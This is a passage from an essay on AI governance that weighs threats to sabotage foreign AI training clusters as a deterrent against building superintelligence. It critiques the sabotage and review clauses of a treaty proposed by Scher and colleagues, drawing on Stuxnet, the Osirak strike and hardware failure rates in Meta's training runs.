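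However, the attacker would have to know what the chips were computing and how close the project was to a dangerous capability. A training run for a superintelligence may look from outside like any other large run, whereas the launch of a hundred missiles is unmistakable. If the threshold for attack is vague, a cautious government may wait too long and a nervous one may attack an ordinary commercial project. The threat also has little effect on a developer that expects its cluster to stay hidden.

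Covert sabotage is also hard to attribute. While training a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Sabotage could easily go unnoticed among so many. This makes retaliation less likely, but a victim that blames faulty hardware won't be deterred from trying the training run again. A government that expects sabotage might also mistake a real hardware fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival.

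Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has mostly delayed them. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret weapons programme. AI developers might respond by moving to smaller, hidden sites, which would make every kind of inspection harder.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage. A member could disable or seize another country's AI hardware if the member had "credible evidence" that the country was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Except in emergencies, the member would have to try sanctions and similar measures first. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

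These conditions improve on unwritten threats, but another clause weakens them. The draft assumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the attacker doesn't have to prove that aim. A run just over the main limit of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.4 million in chip rental and be a quarter the size of the run that produced DeepSeek-R1. A start-up that carelessly broke the rules could therefore give a foreign power a legal basis for a military strike.

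The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it would decide by consensus, so it could not find the United States or China at fault without that country's agreement. The treaty could instead require its technical body to confirm what the chips were doing before anyone attacked them. It would probably still need an exception for emergencies, and a government that wanted to attack could claim it had no time to wait.
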